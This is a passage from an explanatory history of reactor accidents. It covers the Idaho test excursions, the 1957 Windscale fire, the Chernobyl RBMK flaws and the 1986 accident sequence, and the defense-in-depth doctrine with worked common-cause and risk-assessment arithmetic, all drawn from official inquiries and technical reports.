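| BORAX-I, 1953, boiling water | 3.0 | 5 ms | | fuel plates bent |
| SL-1, 1961 | 3.4 | 4 ms | 130 | explosion |
| SPERT, 1962 | about 3.5 | 3.2 ms | 31 | explosion |
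| BORAX-I, 1954, cold water | 4.7 | 2.6 ms | 135 | explosion |
| Nuclear Safety Research Reactor, largest pulse | 4.7 | about 1.2 ms | about 130 | no damage |

EBR-I melted without reaching prompt critical. The Japanese reactor deliberately goes far past prompt critical and releases as much energy as SL-1 did, but it survives because its larger core spreads the heat over more fuel, and that fuel can withstand much higher temperatures than SL-1's aluminum plates could. Once a reactor passes prompt critical, the outcome depends on how soon its own feedback acts and how much heat the fuel can absorb before it fails.

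The SPERT test of November 5, 1962, showed how hard that failure can be to predict. Two earlier tests, with periods of 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds, had only bent some plates and melted a little fuel, and the engineers saw no reason to expect a violent result with a period of 3.2 milliseconds. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the chain reaction behaved almost exactly as predicted and shut itself down. All 270 fuel plates had partly melted by then. About 15 milliseconds later, the molten metal turned the water around it to steam so quickly that the explosion destroyed the core.

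## The Windscale fire, 1957

A reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England. The heat came from energy that had built up in the graphite and from burning metal. The reactor's chain reaction never ran away, unlike those that supplied the heat in the Idaho explosions.

Britain built two reactors at Windscale to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs, and started them in October 1950 and June 1951. *Resolving the Technical Uncertainties in the Decommissioning of an Accident Damaged Reactor* (Cross, Mullineaux and colleagues, 2005) describes Pile 1 as a 2,000-tonne block of graphite with 3,444 horizontal fuel channels. Each channel held 21 cartridges, which were uranium rods sealed in finned aluminum, for a total of about 72,000. Workers pushed new cartridges in at the front, and the used ones fell out of the back into a water-filled duct.

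The designers had considered cooling the piles with water, as at Hanford. But if a pile lost its water, its chain reaction might run away, and they had trouble finding a remote site with enough pure water. Air cooling avoided both problems, but it meant blowing about two tons of air a second over hot uranium and out of a 400-foot chimney.

### Energy stored in graphite

Eugene Wigner, whose group designed the Hanford piles, predicted in 1942 that neutrons would damage graphite, a process now called the Wigner effect. Graphite consists of flat sheets of carbon atoms. Knocking one atom out of place takes about 25 electron volts, and a neutron newly released by fission carries around two million. Many of the displaced atoms lodge between the sheets. This makes the graphite swell and store energy, which is released as heat when the atoms return to the gaps they left.

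At high temperatures, much of this damage in graphite repairs itself as it forms. The average graphite temperature in the Windscale piles was between 20 and 153°C, cool enough for many displaced atoms to stay out of place. *Neutron-Irradiation Induced Magnetization and Persistent Defects at High Temperatures in Graphite* (2020) gives about 200°C as the temperature at which graphite spontaneously releases its stored energy, and 2.7 megajoules per kilogram as a high value for the amount stored. Releasing that much at once would heat the graphite by roughly 1,500°C.

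A release runs away if warming the graphite by one degree frees more stored energy than the warming takes. Near 200°C, warming a kilogram of graphite by one degree takes about 1.2 kilojoules. If that degree frees 1 kilojoule of stored energy, the graphite needs outside heat to keep warming. If it frees 1.5 kilojoules, the graphite heats itself until the stored energy runs low or something carries the heat away.

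The British had graphite pure enough for a reactor, but little experience of how years of neutron bombardment would change it. They knew it would swell, so they left small gaps between the blocks, but they did not allow for the energy it would store. A 1946 American law had ended the wartime exchange of nuclear information, and accounts differ on whether any American warning about stored energy reached the British.

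### Heating the piles on purpose

In 1952, part of Pile 2 grew hotter for no apparent reason, and then part of Pile 1 did too. The operators brought the temperature down with more air. Regions of graphite had warmed to about 50 degrees above their usual temperature, perhaps because someone had rearranged the fuel, and had begun to release their stored energy. *Graphite Decommissioning* (2006), a report from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, dates the first event to May, while the official inquiry of 1957 put it in September.

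From January 1953 the operators deliberately released the energy stored in the graphite. They ran the pile at low power with less cooling than that power required, so that the uranium warmed the graphite until the release began and spread. Then they shut the pile down and let it cool. This kind of repair by heating is called an anneal.

Annealing worked, but less well each time, so past successes were a poor guide to the next attempt. Each heating let some displaced atoms return to their places but moved others into more stable positions, and freeing those took a higher temperature. The operators did not know this mechanism, but they could see that the anneals were getting harder to complete and control, and they worried that energy would keep accumulating until they could no longer contain a release.

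Besides uranium, the pile now held cartridges of lithium and magnesium, two metals that burn readily. Neutrons turned the lithium into tritium for Britain's hydrogen bomb program.

### October 7 to 11

The anneal that began on Monday, October 7, 1957, was the ninth by the inquiry's count. The first heating released less energy than the operators expected, and on Tuesday morning their instruments seemed to show most of the graphite cooling, so they heated the pile again.

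The core's thermocouples, or electrical thermometers, were placed where it got hottest in normal running. With the fans nearly off and the graphite supplying some of the heat, the hottest spots were elsewhere. The inquiry concluded that parts of the pile had still been warming when the second heating began, and that the fire started toward the front of the core, just below the middle.

The written guidance was hardly better. David Mosey, a specialist in reactor accidents, found that the man in charge had only a memo of less than a hundred words to guide him, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

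The operators saw nothing alarming until after the graphite reached its target temperature. They let in air to stop the rise, and the temperature dropped, then rose again, so they let in more. By Thursday, October 10, radioactivity in the chimney was rising and the pile was still getting hotter. The remote scanner that might have located a burst cartridge had jammed. Two men in protective suits pulled a plug out of the front face and saw red-hot uranium. The glowing area was about ten feet by eight.

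Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, left his radiation badge behind so that nobody could send him home for exceeding the dose limit. He looked down inspection holes from the top of the pile and saw the fire glowing at the rear face. He estimated that about 120 channels were burning. *Radiological Consequences*, from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, gives a figure of about 150.

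Workers tried to push the burning cartridges out with steel rods, but the heat had warped the cartridges and they stuck. The workers cleared a ring of undamaged channels as a firebreak. Around dawn on Friday they pumped in carbon dioxide, which had little effect. At those temperatures, magnesium and uranium can burn using the oxygen in carbon dioxide.

The remaining option was water. Hot metal strips oxygen from water and leaves hydrogen, which could have exploded and blown the filters off the chimney. Water in place of air might also have restarted the chain reaction. But thermocouples in the fire had already measured more than 1,200°C, and the managers had received advice that much higher temperatures in the graphite could release more stored energy and set the whole pile alight. Tuohy had the hoses placed about two feet above the fire and stayed in the building while the water came on.

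The water caused no explosion, but for an hour it had little effect on the fire. Then Tuohy switched off the fans, which had been running to keep conditions bearable for the men at the front face. The flames died down quickly, and within a few hours the fire was out. According to EPRI, the dramatic change came from stopping the air, though the water, which ran for another 30 hours, carried away heat that could have restarted the fire. The air was the reactor's coolant, but it had also supplied the fire with oxygen since it began, and every increase in airflow to lower the temperature had supplied more.

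### The inquiry and the cause

William Penney, who ran Britain's bomb design work, led the inquiry. *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* records that his committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits between October 17 and 25. The committee reported the next day.

The committee blamed the second heating, which it judged "too soon and too rapidly applied". It thought the heating had most likely split one or more uranium cartridges, and that the exposed uranium had smoldered through October 9 until its heat, together with further energy released from the graphite, set fire to neighboring cartridges. The committee could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had failed first. It praised how the staff fought the fire but severely criticized the organization.

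Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the report secret. He was negotiating with the United States over nuclear cooperation and feared the effect of such a critical document. The government instead published a shorter white paper that blamed the accident partly on poor instruments and partly on the operators' faults of judgment. The full report came out in January 1988. Lorna Arnold, the historian who had pressed for its release, thought the white paper had treated the operators unfairly, because by October 1957 an accident "had become inevitable". She had a good case, at least about the men on shift, given the misplaced thermocouples and the missing instructions.

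Nobody has settled which cartridge failed first. Wichner and Ball (1999), in *Potential Damage to Gas-Cooled Graphite Reactors Due to Severe Accidents*, favored the lithium-magnesium cartridges, whose metal mixture melts abruptly at about 436°C. A British engineer had made a similar argument in a memorandum three months after the fire, writing that the cartridges were so sensitive to temperature that they probably determined how far the fire spread. Cross and colleagues still called the cause "a source of conjecture" in 2005, when about 15 tonnes of uranium remained in the core and no one had yet been able to inspect the burned part from inside.

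Whether the graphite burned is also disputed. EPRI's investigators insist that it "merely oxidised", since graphite is very hard to ignite and witnesses saw flames only at the rear of the channels, where carbon monoxide met fresh air. They also cite a deliberately pessimistic estimate that the burned zone lost 21% of its graphite on average and up to 35% in the worst blocks. The distinction hardly matters to anyone living downwind, but it affects how safe other reactors are thought to be. If graphite needs both outside heat and a steady supply of air to keep oxidizing, the hot graphite reactors cooled with carbon dioxide that Britain built for its power stations are much safer than the Windscale fire might suggest.

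### Cockcroft's filters

The square bulges near the tops of the Windscale chimneys held filters, installed because of a calculation by Terence Price, a young physicist at the Harwell laboratory. In 1947 he worked out what would happen if a pile caught fire and its cooling air carried the radioactivity away. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter that much air: "Two tons of air go up chimney every second."

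Price took his worry to his superiors, and it reached John Cockcroft, Harwell's director. Cockcroft came back from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. By then the chimneys were too far along to put filters at the base, so builders had to install them at the top. The engineers who had to pay for the change and accept the delay called the filters "Cockcroft's follies".

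Price and Cockcroft feared a specific accident, which *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) describes as uranium burning at the rear of the pile. A cartridge might miss the water duct, break open on the floor and catch fire, and the draft would carry the oxide dust up the chimney. The fear was realistic, because early in the piles' operation staff found that the air had pushed more than 140 cartridges partly out of their channels and left them hanging from the back.

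The filters were more than a general precaution, because their advocates had foreseen that uranium would burn and that the air would spread it. They had not foreseen the cause. Price made his calculation five years before anyone at Windscale saw a release of Wigner energy, and he feared a much smaller fire than one in 150 channels. The filters could still help because they caught dust, whatever had set the uranium alight. But because they were chosen to catch dust, they let through much of the iodine, which leaves hot fuel as a vapor.

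### What the filters held back

The filters cannot have stopped as much as 90% of the iodine-131, the most dangerous substance in the first weeks, though they may have stopped that much of the dust. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* says they stopped roughly 90% of the escaping radioactive material, and other popular accounts say they stopped 95% of the dust.

The best current estimate of the iodine that escaped is 1,800 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second). At its full power of 180 megawatts, the pile would have contained about 160,000 terabecquerels. About 4% of its channels burned. Allowing for three days of decay after the shutdown, and for more fission near the middle of the core, those channels held perhaps 5,000 to 8,000 terabecquerels. If the filters had caught 90% of the iodine, the fire would have had to release 18,000 terabecquerels, at least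 twice as much as the burning channels contained. On these estimates, between a fifth and a third of the iodine in those channels escaped.

Even the amount of radioactive material that escaped had to be inferred. The pile's instruments recorded little of use, so *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957* (Garland and Wakeford, 2007) estimated the release from environmental contamination and a new analysis of the weather. An earlier estimate was 740 terabecquerels of iodine. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reported that the revision doubled the estimated release and added several dozen cancers to the previous estimate. Polonium-210 also escaped, and official assessments left it out until 1983.

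Iodine falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk concentrate the iodine in their thyroid glands. The authorities therefore banned milk from an area that grew to about 500 square kilometers. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) reports that farmers and dairies poured away about three million liters over roughly six weeks. The ban was meant to keep a child's thyroid dose under 200 milligray. The highest dose measured in a child was 160 milligray, but some untested children may have received up to 360. By one estimate, a fully effective ban would have halved the total thyroid dose in Cumbria. Much of the protection against iodine thus came from a measure that officials worked out after the fire had started.

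Early calculations suggested about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe, eight of them in the affected parts of Cumbria. McNally and colleagues followed people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958. Among the 4,709 born in the more contaminated areas, they found five cases of thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020. At the rate in the rest of the county, there would have been about seven. Because the numbers are so small, the true rate could still have been up to 56% higher than in the rest of the county.

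The British government estimated in 1988 that the fire would cause about 100 deaths from all cancers combined over 40 to 50 years. No study could detect so few deaths among the country's ordinary cancer deaths. The men who fought the fire were easier to trace, and *Mortality and cancer registration experience* (2010) found no measurable effect on the health of the workers involved after 50 years, although the group was too small to reveal a slight effect.

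## Chernobyl, 1986

The designers of the Windscale piles chose air cooling partly because the power of a water-cooled graphite reactor might rise out of control if it lost its water. Soviet designers combined graphite with boiling water in the RBMK, a power reactor that first ran near Leningrad in 1973. Early on April 26, 1986, the power of an RBMK at Chernobyl, north of Kiev, rose out of control during a safety test, and the reactor exploded.

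That August, Soviet officials told an international meeting that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules, and the IAEA's safety advisers found this plausible. Their second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), usually called INSAG-7, puts much more of the blame on the reactor's design. It reprints two Soviet reports from 1991. One is by a commission led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had joined the nuclear regulator. The other is by a group that included the reactor's designers.

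### Steam and graphite

The core was a cylinder of graphite 7 meters high and nearly 12 meters across. Water boiled as it flowed up through about 1,660 tubes that held the fuel.

Because the reactor used graphite as the moderator and its water absorbed neutrons, steam could raise k. The effect depended on what else in the core absorbed neutrons. A new core contained about 240 extra absorbers, and reactivity fell by 0.00013 for each 1% of the coolant's volume that became steam. As the fuel burned up, the operators removed the absorbers to get more energy from the fuel. The same 1% of steam then raised reactivity by 0.00020 to 0.00025.

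Losing all the water would therefore add 0.020 to 0.025 in reactivity. The IAEA puts this at four to five dollars, which makes a dollar about 0.005 in partly used fuel. That range includes the 4.7 dollars at which BORAX-I blew up.

The designers had instead calculated that reactivity would rise by two dollars as the water thinned out and then drop below zero, so a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down. Measurements at the Leningrad reactor, which began in 1973, showed the steam effect climbing from −0.22 dollars with 211 extra absorbers to +5.1 dollars with 32. Nobody measured or calculated it below half power.

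The other dangerous feature was in the control rods. Most of the 211 rods entered the core from above, and nearly all of these had a graphite section about 4.5 meters long hanging below the absorber. When an operator pulled the absorber out, the graphite took its place and kept out water that would have absorbed neutrons. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water above it and 1.25 meters below.

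When such a rod started down, its absorber lowered the reactivity at the top of the core, while its graphite pushed out the lower column of water and raised the reactivity at the bottom. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated which effect was larger. A shutdown removed reactivity overall if the neutrons were most plentiful in the middle of the core, but added it if they peaked near the top and bottom with a dip between. The amount added hardly depended on the exact shape of this double-peaked distribution.

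It also mattered how many rods were already partway in, since those began absorbing at once. Operators tracked this as the operating reactivity margin, or rod reserve, which is the number of fully inserted rods that would absorb as much as all the rods then in the core. The rods moved at only 0.4 meters a second and took 18 seconds to go in fully. Calculations made after the accident show what a shutdown would do in its first seconds:

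| Rod reserve | Effect of a shutdown |
|---|---|
| about 30 | strong reduction in reactivity |
| about 15 | removes less than one dollar in the first 6 seconds |
| 7 | adds reactivity for the first 8 seconds |

### What specialists knew by 1984

On November 30, 1975, a fuel channel failed in the first Leningrad reactor and radioactive material escaped. The historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call it the largest accident of the period before Chernobyl and a precursor to it. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the channel. Steinberg's commission found this unconvincing because the specialists who reviewed reactor safety afterward had asked for a faster emergency shutdown to offset the reactivity that steam releases, which had nothing to do with manufacturing. The reactor had also been running with a reserve of well below 15 control rods.

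Engineers raised the fuel's enrichment from 1.8% to 2% and added automatic controls for separate regions of the core. The steam effect still approached five dollars as the new fuel burned up. The people in charge of running the other RBMKs never learned the real causes of the accident. In 1980 NIKIET, the institute that designed the reactor, listed the factors that affected its safety. One was that a smaller rod reserve made almost every feedback coefficient more positive.

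Measurements in late 1983 showed the rod effect during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and of Chernobyl's Unit 4. On February 2, 1984, NIKIET sent a letter about it to a mailing list that included Chernobyl's director. The website Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation. Lowering the 24 emergency rods from the top had at first raised the reactivity by 0.03 dollars. Dropping all the rods together had never raised it, because up to a few dozen were always partway in. In the letter, NIKIET correctly explained the cause, including the role of the columns of water, and called the effect "a known phenomenon".

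NIKIET proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the rest at least half a meter inside the core. This limit was weak because the other 61 rods, each inserted half a meter into a seven-meter core, would amount to between four and five fully inserted rods, while the operating rules already required 15. Even so, nobody added the limit to the operating instructions.

Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, had sent a stronger warning in December 1983. The institute described how an emergency shutdown could add reactivity after a cut to half power, and thought that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

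So the specialists understood how the flaw worked and when it would appear, but not how large it could become. Three hundredths of a dollar of reactivity is harmless, and computer models that could simulate neutrons, heat and steam throughout the core became available only shortly before the accident. Steinberg's commission concluded that the designers had never estimated the possible consequences.

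Failing to fix a known flaw in the control rods was a different kind of failure, which better models would not have prevented. The 1965 draft design had absorbers and graphite sections long enough to cover the whole core, so engineers had known for twenty years how to build a rod without the flaw. The IAEA reports a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Nobody outside the ministry responsible for the design could insist on a fix, because the nuclear regulator had been part of that ministry until about 1984.

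Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that economics had always taken priority over safety. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas, and its factories could make parts for the RBMK much more easily than the large steel vessels needed for its other main reactor design.

### The night of April 25 to 26

If a plant loses its electricity supply, its cooling pumps stop until backup power arrives. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the test was meant to show that a turbine could shorten this gap by powering the pumps as it slowed down. The plant had run versions of the test in 1982, 1984 and 1985. This time the plan was to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of its maximum.

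| Time | Event | Power (megawatts of heat) | Rod reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 25, 1:06 a.m. | operators start lowering the power | 3,200 | 31 |
| 7:10 a.m. | | 1,500 | 13.2 |
| 11:10 p.m. | reduction resumes after a delay | about 1,600 | 26 |
| April 26, 12:28 a.m. | power collapses | 500, then 30 | |
| 1:03 a.m. | power steady | 200 | |
| 1:22:30 a.m. | last full record of the core | 200 | 8 |
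| 1:23:04 a.m. | test begins | 200 | |
| 1:23:40 a.m. | operator presses the shutdown button | about 200 | |
| 1:23:43 a.m. | alarms for high and fast-rising power | over 530 | |
| 1:23:49 a.m. | alarm for pressure around the core | | |

The grid controller in Kiev caused the delay by asking the plant on the afternoon of April 25 to keep supplying power. The reactor ran at half power until late that evening. During that time the rod reserve recovered, after dropping as xenon built up following the first power reduction.

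At 12:28 a.m. the operators were switching from one automatic control system to another when the power fell almost to zero. Xenon accumulated again, and they had to pull out more rods to bring the power back. They could not get above 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

By then the reactor was in almost exactly the state in which a shutdown would add reactivity. Nearly all the rods were at the top. Xenon was heaviest in the middle of the core, so the neutron flux peaked near the top and bottom, and the upper and lower halves behaved almost like separate reactors. Because the power was so low, little cool water was coming back from the turbine, and the water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling. A small rise in power could therefore fill the lower part of the core with steam.

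When the test began, four of the eight main pumps started to slow down. Over the next 35 seconds the flow of water dropped by 10 to 15%. Steinberg's commission found no increase in power in the records for this period, and the automatic control rods were still able to control it.

Then an operator pressed the button. The rods moved at 0.4 meters a second, so they needed about three seconds to push out the lower columns of water. The first power alarms came three seconds after the press. According to calculations, nearly all of the power shifted to the bottom two meters of the core. Depending on the reactor's condition, a slice of an RBMK core needs to be 0.7 to 2 meters high to sustain a chain reaction by itself.

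Fuel in the lower core overheated and burst. This made more steam, which added reactivity. Tubes began to rupture. The enclosure around the core could vent steam from only two broken tubes, so the pressure lifted its 2,000-tonne lid, tore the remaining tubes loose and jammed the rods about halfway in. World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* puts the peak power at around 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

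### Fifteen rods

The operating rules set the normal rod reserve at full power at 26 to 30. Going lower required the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately. They broke this rule on the night of the accident, and by the computer's figures they had also broken it for about six hours the previous morning. (The computer was leaving out the 12 automatic rods at the time, as an operator noted in the log.)

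The reserve served three purposes, but the operators knew about only one. They needed some rods partway in to even out the power across a very large core. They did not know that pulling rods out also strengthened the steam effect and could make the emergency shutdown add reactivity, so they took a low reserve to mean only that the reactor would be harder to control.

The operators probably did not know how low the reserve was. The operating procedures did not list it among the important reactor parameters. A low reserve triggered no alarm or automatic shutdown, although Soviet regulations required warning signals when a parameter approached a dangerous level. A computer about 50 meters from the controls took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the reserve. The figure of eight rods was calculated after the accident, at another plant, from Chernobyl's magnetic tape.

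Obeying the rule might not have been enough either. Steinberg's commission described a sequence in which nobody breaks any rule. A fault on the grid causes a reactor at full power, with 26 rods in reserve, to drop automatically to 200 or 300 megawatts. About an hour later, xenon has reduced the reserve to fewer than 15 rods. The operators follow the rule and shut the reactor down, which destroys it.

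Several of the operators' other supposed violations turned out not to be violations. No rule prohibited running below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps, and the procedures required them to disable one of the automatic shutdowns at low power. They had the chief engineer's approval to switch off the emergency cooling system, and doing so did not affect the accident. The IAEA still criticized them severely for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. That criticism is fair because they knew the reactor was not in the condition the test called for, even if they could not have known why that was so dangerous.

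### What remains disputed

Nobody knows for certain why the operator pressed the button. The Soviet account of 1986 suggested the power was already rising. Steinberg says the test was finished and the shift supervisor had ordered a routine shutdown, and his account fits the records better. The first IAEA report blamed the power collapse at 12:28 on an operator's mistake, but Steinberg's commission could not determine the cause.

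Specialists also disagreed about whether the rods could have started the runaway by themselves. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data and ruled out all but the rod effect. But when three groups later simulated the shutdown, the total power rose to 3.5 times its initial value in NIKIET's model, about 9 times in another and about 80 times in the Kurchatov Institute's. None of the three models reproduced the alarms at three seconds.

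NIKIET concluded that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and that something else must have contributed, such as steam bubbles disrupting the pumps. It had designed the rods, so it had an interest in this answer. The pumps' designers found that the pumps had worked steadily until the runaway began. The calculations are so sensitive that a 20% change in the assumed starting distribution of power can raise the number of destroyed fuel assemblies from 5 to 40. The IAEA called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor".

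INSAG-7 argues that running all eight pumps helped bring the water entering the core close to boiling, which left the reactor more unstable. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, called this false in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) and said he had told the IAEA so in 1987.

INSAG-7 questions whether it matters which weakness came first. The steam effect was so strong that night that a failed pump or a broken tube could have set off much the same accident.

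### Changes to the surviving reactors

Less than a month and a half after the accident, Soviet officials announced the main safety measures for the remaining RBMKs. They could move this fast because engineers had already proposed many of the remedies, including longer absorbers and a separate fast shutdown system.

| | April 1986 | By 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added by losing all the water | 4 to 5 dollars | about 1 dollar |
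| Extra absorbers in the core | 1 (at Chernobyl 4) | 80 to 90 |
| Normal rod reserve | 26 to 30 | 43 to 48 |
| Reserve at which operators must shut down | 15 | 30 |
| Time for the rods to go in | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Fast emergency rods | none | 24, in under 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | no limit | 700 megawatts |

New control rods left no column of water at the bottom of the core. The fast rods remove more than two dollars of reactivity, twice what a complete loss of water would now add. The extra absorbers take up neutrons, so the reactors need fuel enriched to 2.4%. The IAEA warned that if operators used the richer fuel to run each load longer, plutonium would build up and strengthen the steam effect again, undoing some of the improvement.

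A numerical display in the control room now shows the rod reserve. Specialists from the Kurchatov Institute had concluded by 1990 that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions" and that a reactor should shut itself down when an important parameter passes its limit.

Engineers also began enlarging the vents around the core to handle nine or ten broken tubes instead of two. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International about thirty years later that nobody had tested this by experiment.

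## Defense in depth in power reactors

Unlike Chernobyl's RBMK, most power reactors outside the Soviet Union had a sealed containment building strong enough to hold the steam from a broken coolant pipe. The building is part of a doctrine called defense in depth, in which designers place several barriers and safeguards between the radioactive material and the public, and plan for any one of them to fail. NRC's *Defense in Depth* traces the name to the First World War, when French and German armies adopted deep systems of trenches and strong points instead of relying on a single front line that an enemy could break through.

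### From distance to barriers

Distance came first. In 1950 a committee advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed that nobody should live within a certain radius of a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

By this rule, Hanford's B reactor needed 5 miles at 250 megawatts. A large modern power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat and would need 17 miles, which would rule out most sites near the cities that use the electricity. Containment let designers replace some of that distance with a steel shell. In the early 1950s General Electric built a test reactor for submarines inside a steel sphere 225 feet across at West Milton, New York, and commercial plants later used containment too.

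*Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea through six decades of official papers. In 1956 the AEC's acting chairman, Willard Libby, told a senator that a reactor's owner had to identify every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, make such accidents acceptably improbable, and rely on containment and isolation if one happened anyway. A year later, in its first study of severe accidents, the AEC promised "multiple lines of defense". By 1967 its deputy director of regulation, Clifford Beck, was describing three such lines: high quality in design and construction, systems to keep a mishap from getting worse, and systems to confine whatever escaped.

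The barriers turned out to be less independent than they had seemed, because a loss of cooling could breach them all in turn. Fission products keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, about 6.5% of full power at first and 1.5% an hour later, which is 45 megawatts in a 3,000-megawatt reactor. By the mid-1960s, reactors had become so large that an uncooled core could melt through its metal tubes, then the reactor vessel, and perhaps the containment. Regulators therefore began to depend heavily on emergency cooling.

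### Five levels

The IAEA's safety advisers set out five levels of defense in 1988 and described them in more detail in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). The examples here are from water-cooled reactors.

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures | thick, well-inspected steel in the vessel and pipes |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation | a relief valve that opens when the coolant pressure rises |
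| 3 | Control accidents the designers planned for | emergency pumps that refill the reactor after a pipe breaks |
| 4 | Limit accidents worse than the designers planned for | pumping in any fresh water available, or venting the containment through filters |
| 5 | Protect people from a release | sheltering, evacuation and food bans |

The first four levels protect a series of physical barriers: the ceramic fuel, the metal tubes around it (the cladding), the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment.

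The IAEA wants the levels to be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. It also warns that having several levels does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. American practice has been looser. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* describes how the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running with two known safety problems. The agency had argued that an accident was unlikely or that a backup would probably limit the damage. The group accepts that this reasoning would have been sound for either problem alone.

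### Any single failure

American design rules require a safety function to survive the failure of any single component. If one pump can keep the core cool after a pipe breaks, the plant needs at least two such pumps, each with its own power supply. Designers can apply the rule without knowing how often pumps fail, much as specialists at fuel plants apply double contingency.

The rule does not cover an operator who switches off both pumps. It also cannot apply to the reactor vessel, because no pump could keep water around the core if the vessel burst. For the vessel, the IAEA accepts careful choice of materials, regular inspection and extra margin in place of a backup.

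### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose a plant has three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million demands:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a fire or the same maintenance mistake. If p is the chance that one barrier fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of losing all three is

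P = βp + [(1 − β)p]³ = 0.0005 + 0.00000086 ≈ 0.0005

or about once in 2,000 demands, 500 times worse than before. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more barriers of the same type achieves very little:

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
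| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Three barriers that each fail once in 100 demands would all fail together once in a million demands if their failures were independent. For the actual rate to be within a factor of two of that, no more than about one in 10,000 of a barrier's failures could have a cause shared by all three. Nobody could establish that by observing the barriers, because 10,000 failures would take about a million demands.

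In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed that such causes were real. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam packed around electrical cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. These systems were designed to be separate, but their cables ran through the same space. The operators kept the core covered with pumps meant for other purposes.

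Designers reduce shared causes of failure by putting duplicate equipment in separate rooms and using different kinds of equipment for the same job. Two identical diesel generators might both fail because of the same bad part, but a diesel generator and a steam-driven pump probably would not.

### Layers against calculations

Drouin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of defense in depth is to keep risk acceptably low "regardless of lack of knowledge". A 1980 report for the NRC gave the same reason for backup equipment and wide margins: no body of knowledge can be complete enough to reduce the risks to zero.

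The alternative is to calculate the risk and add layers where the result is too high or too uncertain. Probabilistic risk assessment starts from events that could upset a plant and follows what might happen next. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 20 years. If both emergency generators then fail once in 1,000 times, and the operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of five, this sequence damages the core at a rate of

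0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years. Analysts add up hundreds of sequences to get a total for the plant. The first large study of this kind, which the NRC published in 1975, put the rate of core melting at about once in 20,000 years for each reactor.

The NRC's independent expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), took up the disagreement in a 1999 letter, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, which criticizes "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" to block changes that risk calculations supported. A paper attached to the letter calls the two positions structuralist and rationalist. A structuralist asks what would happen if a given barrier failed, and wants a containment and an emergency plan however low the calculated probability of an accident. A rationalist sets numerical targets, calculates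 whether a plant meets them, and adds protection to make up for uncertainty in the result.

The difference can be large in practice. The committee gave the example of a plant whose core is damaged once in 10,000 years. Analyses showed that such a plant could generally meet the NRC's target for the risk of early deaths even if its containment failed in half of those accidents. Two NRC commissioners had attached views to the agency's 1986 safety goals that included a much stricter standard, that a containment should fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe accidents. The committee acknowledged that on a fully rationalist view a plant might not need a containment.

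The rationalists had a good argument from history. Analysts who examined one barrier at a time had missed some serious kinds of accident, and found them only when they began to calculate risks for the whole plant. In one, high-pressure coolant bursts into low-pressure pipes that run outside the containment, so a single leak bypasses it. The rationalists' case is weaker for causes that nobody has thought to include. A risk calculation for the Hanford reactors in early 1944 would have omitted xenon. The committee noted that fire studies left out smoke damage, and recommended extra barriers there because the calculation was incomplete. As a compromise, the attached paper proposed keeping prevention and containment as fixed requirements and using calculations to decide how much protection to add within each.

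The two approaches also depend on each other. The IAEA points out that when a plant has several independent levels of defense, each component needs only moderate reliability, so its failure rate is high enough to measure. An analyst can test a claim that a pump fails once in 100 starts, but not a claim that it fails once in a million.

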